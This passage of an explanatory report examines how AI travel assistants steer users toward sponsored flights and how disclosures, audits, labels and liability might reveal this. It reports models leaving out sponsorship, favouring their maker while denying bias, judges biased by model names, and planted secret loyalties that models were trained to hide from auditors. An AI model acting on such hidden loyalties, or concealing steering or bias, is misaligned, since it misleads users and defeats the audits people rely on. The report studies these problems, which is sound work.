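| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 2% |

The 89% and 98% figures cover only the replies in which the model raised a sponsored flight unasked. GPT-5.1 did this in 88% of conversations, so it raised a sponsored flight without saying it was sponsored in about 78% of all conversations. No user asked whether the flight was sponsored, and the prompt did not tell the model to hide the sponsorship. The figures therefore measure how often the models left out the sponsorship, and do not show how they would have answered a direct question.

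Grok mentioned sponsorship most often, but it also steered users hardest, praising the sponsored flights nearly every time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never mentioned sponsorship, but it always gave the price and hardly ever praised the sponsored flight, so a traveller could easily turn the suggestion down. Ranking these assistants by how often they disclose sponsorship would therefore put the one that steered users hardest first.

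An accurate disclosure would also have to vary with the user. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off, such as surgeons and lawyers, and to 49% of those who seemed poorer. Even a correct overall rate published by Larkfare would understate the steering for some travellers and overstate it for others.

### A replication and a one-sentence defence

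*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments in May on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models, some of them released in 2026, recommended the sponsored flight an average of 46.9% of the time, ranging from 17% to 81%. For GPT-3.5, one of the OpenAI models, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by nearly 80. A traveller who learned the exact commission would therefore have learned very little about how strongly this model was steering her.

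The replication casts doubt on the exact rates of non-disclosure. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether a reply revealed the sponsorship. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three judges, two OpenAI models found an undisclosed sponsor in 33% and 34% of them, while an open-weight model found one in only 5%. In an early run, the judge could see the models' private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure, even though no traveller would have seen it. People would have to read a sample of the replies to settle which judge was right.

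Maier and colleagues then added a sentence to the traveller's request, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral table and pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI ones. The table may account for little of the drop, because asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table reduced the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%.

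Travellers can evidently override a mild instruction from the operator if they know what to ask for. Asking protects them less when they care about comfort or punctuality, which are harder to rank than price. The model in the experiment was shown both flights. If Larkfare's search tool had left out the cheapest one, asking would not have helped at all.

### What models can report about their own training

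Wu and colleagues named the sponsors in the prompt, so every model had the facts it needed for an honest disclosure. But if a model favours an airline because of its training, no text available to it records that preference.

Some experiments suggest that models can report such preferences anyway. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices. The training did not describe this tendency, but the models called themselves risk-seeking when asked how they chose between lotteries. In a later study, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to weigh the features of a decision by randomly chosen amounts, and it could state those amounts fairly accurately without seeing its own decisions. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), a very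 small change to a model is enough for this kind of self-description, though the effect is specific to the subject of the training. On this evidence, a model that Orrin had trained to favour Corvo might report that preference if a traveller asked.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) reached a much less hopeful result with 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They measured how often each model misbehaved, for instance by abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the model to predict these rates. The correlation between predicted and actual rates (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship) was 0.04 when the models were given only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions.

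That modest success did not come from self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models what capable AI agents in general would do, the answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well as its answers about itself had (0.28). Other models' predictions about themselves predicted that behaviour better (0.35). Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. On tests where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The larger, newer models did not do detectably better than the small ones.

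The two sets of findings are compatible. Betley and colleagues gave their models one strong, unusual tendency and asked about it directly. Blandfort and Pawar tested habits that had arisen in ordinary training, and mainly scored whether a model could identify the situations in which it would misbehave more. A model might therefore report a deliberate, consistent preference for Corvo but not a slight one that its developer never intended. A traveller who hears "I have no favourites" cannot tell whether the model would have reported a preference if it had one.

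### Models that favour their maker

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found an unintended preference in several recent models. In one test, a user with an interesting job had been offered a duller, better-paid one and asked only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. The researchers changed only the names of the two companies. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more interesting. When the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic, 15% did. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

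A user could not detect the bias from one conversation, because each paper cited in a biased answer might be real and each summary defensible. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when Anthropic had made the job offer, and in 6% when Anthropic was the current employer. The bias was also larger when Anthropic had made the offer, so the warnings appeared more often where users needed them. Most other models mentioned a possible bias in less than 1% of their answers.

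Mentioning a possible conflict of interest is still vague. In another test, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. Their reasoning often mentioned the conflict of interest, but rarely its effect on the estimate. The user would have learned to be careful, but not that the estimate was too low.

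Models also denied a bias that researchers could measure. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude models' reasoning often contained promises to ignore the donation, while the estimate moved step by step to the side that triggered it. The researchers conclude that such a model is either unaware of what it is doing or dishonest about it. A user would be misinformed in both cases.

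These tests show that a loyalty can exist without any instruction from an operator, so Larkfare could publish its whole prompt without revealing such a loyalty. The tests do not rank the companies fairly, because the researchers developed most of them on Claude models and many of the biases were small.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency to serve a particular person, organisation or office. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on AI systems with hidden goals, distinguishes loyalties that someone inserts on purpose from those that arise by accident. An employee could insert one by tampering with training data. The essay suggests that Grok's habit of looking up Elon Musk's views may have been something like an accidental loyalty.

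Users cannot rely on any disclosure to reveal a secret loyalty, even if everyone who writes one is sincere. Larkfare can describe only the arrangements it knows about. Orrin's published rules describe how the company wants its model to behave. The model itself could describe the loyalty, but whoever inserted the loyalty would have wanted to prevent that.

To study how to find hidden goals, researchers plant them in test models and ask auditors to look for them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the planted objective in a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues. It also describes a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models were trained not to confess when asked.

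An AI investigator questioned each model and could make ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% when it also had the most helpful extra tool. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might do better. But real auditors would not know there was exactly one thing to find.

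Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that questioning and outside testing missed a planted loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom it served, while checks of the training data did better. A list of possible beneficiaries therefore helps auditors. The essay on secret loyalties argues that so few people and organisations are worth planting a loyalty to that auditors could check them one by one. The list for a travel assistant would be even shorter, because the number of airlines is limited.

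Detection is improving. In November, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reported a method that worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had selected these from 13 because they showed the planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it. The result is encouraging for detecting loyalties that appear readily, but it is weaker evidence about faint or rare ones.

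### What a published prompt would leave unverified

If Larkfare published its system prompt, readers could check the disclosure against it. If the prompt said "recommend partner airlines first", the statement "No airline influences our recommendations" would be plainly false. Readers would still have to trust that the published text was complete and current.

They would also find it hard to judge from the wording how strong the steering is. Wu and colleagues tried three versions of the sponsorship instruction. One asked the model to prioritise displaying sponsors' flights, and another asked it to guide customers towards buying them. The second sounds more forceful, but the models' recommendations did not differ significantly. The choice of model made a much larger difference, as the gap between Grok and Claude in the first experiment shows.

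Reassuring lines in a prompt can be just as misleading. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, most models recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended more. Another prompt told models to promote two payday lenders only when they believed it necessary for the user's benefit, yet nine of the ten models tested suggested them to people in financial trouble at least 60% of the time. A journalist who read either prompt would probably have concluded that it protected users.

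### What an outside audit would leave unverified

An auditor can measure behaviour directly by changing one fact and comparing the answers. Betley and colleagues swapped company names, and Wu and colleagues drew the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so that a model's bias toward a particular airline could not be mistaken for an effect of sponsorship. An auditor with access to Larkfare's system could use the same method to check a claim such as "we usually recommend them even when another flight would suit you better".

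Measuring a common bias takes a manageable amount of work. To estimate a rate of about 60% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs roughly 370 test requests. She needs about 370 more for each kind of traveller she wants to report on separately. But if the assistant has another loyalty that affects only one conversation in 1,000, and her requests resemble ordinary conversations, she has a 69% chance of never encountering it in 370 requests. So although a clean audit is good evidence about the biases the auditor looked for, it is weak evidence that there are no others.

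The result also applies only to the version she tested. Larkfare could change its prompt the next day, or Orrin could update the model, so she would have to repeat the audit or draw on records of live conversations.

Auditors increasingly use AI for this work, and that AI can have loyalties of its own. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to choose the best of four answers to each question in a set. One model had written all four, but the file randomly attributed them to different models. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent chose answers labeled with the name of an older Claude model 37% of the time and those labeled with the name of OpenAI's GPT-4o 26% of the time. None of the agents' explanations mentioned the names. In a test with general questions, telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias, so an auditor should hide the maker's name from an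 AI judge where possible.

### Labels that the model does not write

Larkfare does not have to rely on the model to disclose a payment. Its booking software already records which airlines pay, because it has to collect the money, and could print "This airline pays us $30" beside a flight whatever the model wrote. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026), which examines how companies try to influence AI answers, similarly proposes that platforms label an answer when its sources show clear commercial signals, such as the tracking codes that earn a website a commission. Platforms would also test how often the labels were wrong and publish the results.

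This would prevent the most common failure in Wu and colleagues' experiment, in which the model had the facts but left them out. An auditor could also compare the labels with Larkfare's accounts, but could not use the accounts to check how strongly the assistant favoured the paying airlines or whether it had a preference that involved no payment. Some labels would appear on answers that the payment had not affected, so the proposal includes a note that a commercial signal does not make an answer wrong.

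### What liability would leave unverified

Companies are already held responsible for some of what their chatbots say. Wu and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and a 2020 FTC complaint against LendEDU, a website that presented its rankings of financial products as objective although companies could pay for a higher place. By the same reasoning, Larkfare could be liable for a false claim of neutrality whether a manager or the assistant wrote it. The FTC's 2026 proposal would extend this liability to some undisclosed steering.

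Liability gives a company a reason to find out what its assistant does before making claims about it. But it works only if someone discovers that a claim is false, and a traveller who overpays by $60 rarely will. Liability therefore depends on audits or on records that a court can demand. Penalties can also deter an employee from planting a loyalty, as the essay on secret loyalties points out, but deterrence doesn't work when training produces a loyalty by accident. In that case Larkfare and Orrin could both have made their statements in good faith, and a court would have to decide whether they should have tested more.

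The wording of the rule would matter too. If the law punished false statements but not vague ones, Larkfare's lawyers would prefer "we may earn commission" to a sentence that named four airlines and admitted to favouring them, because the vaguer notice would be almost impossible to prove false.
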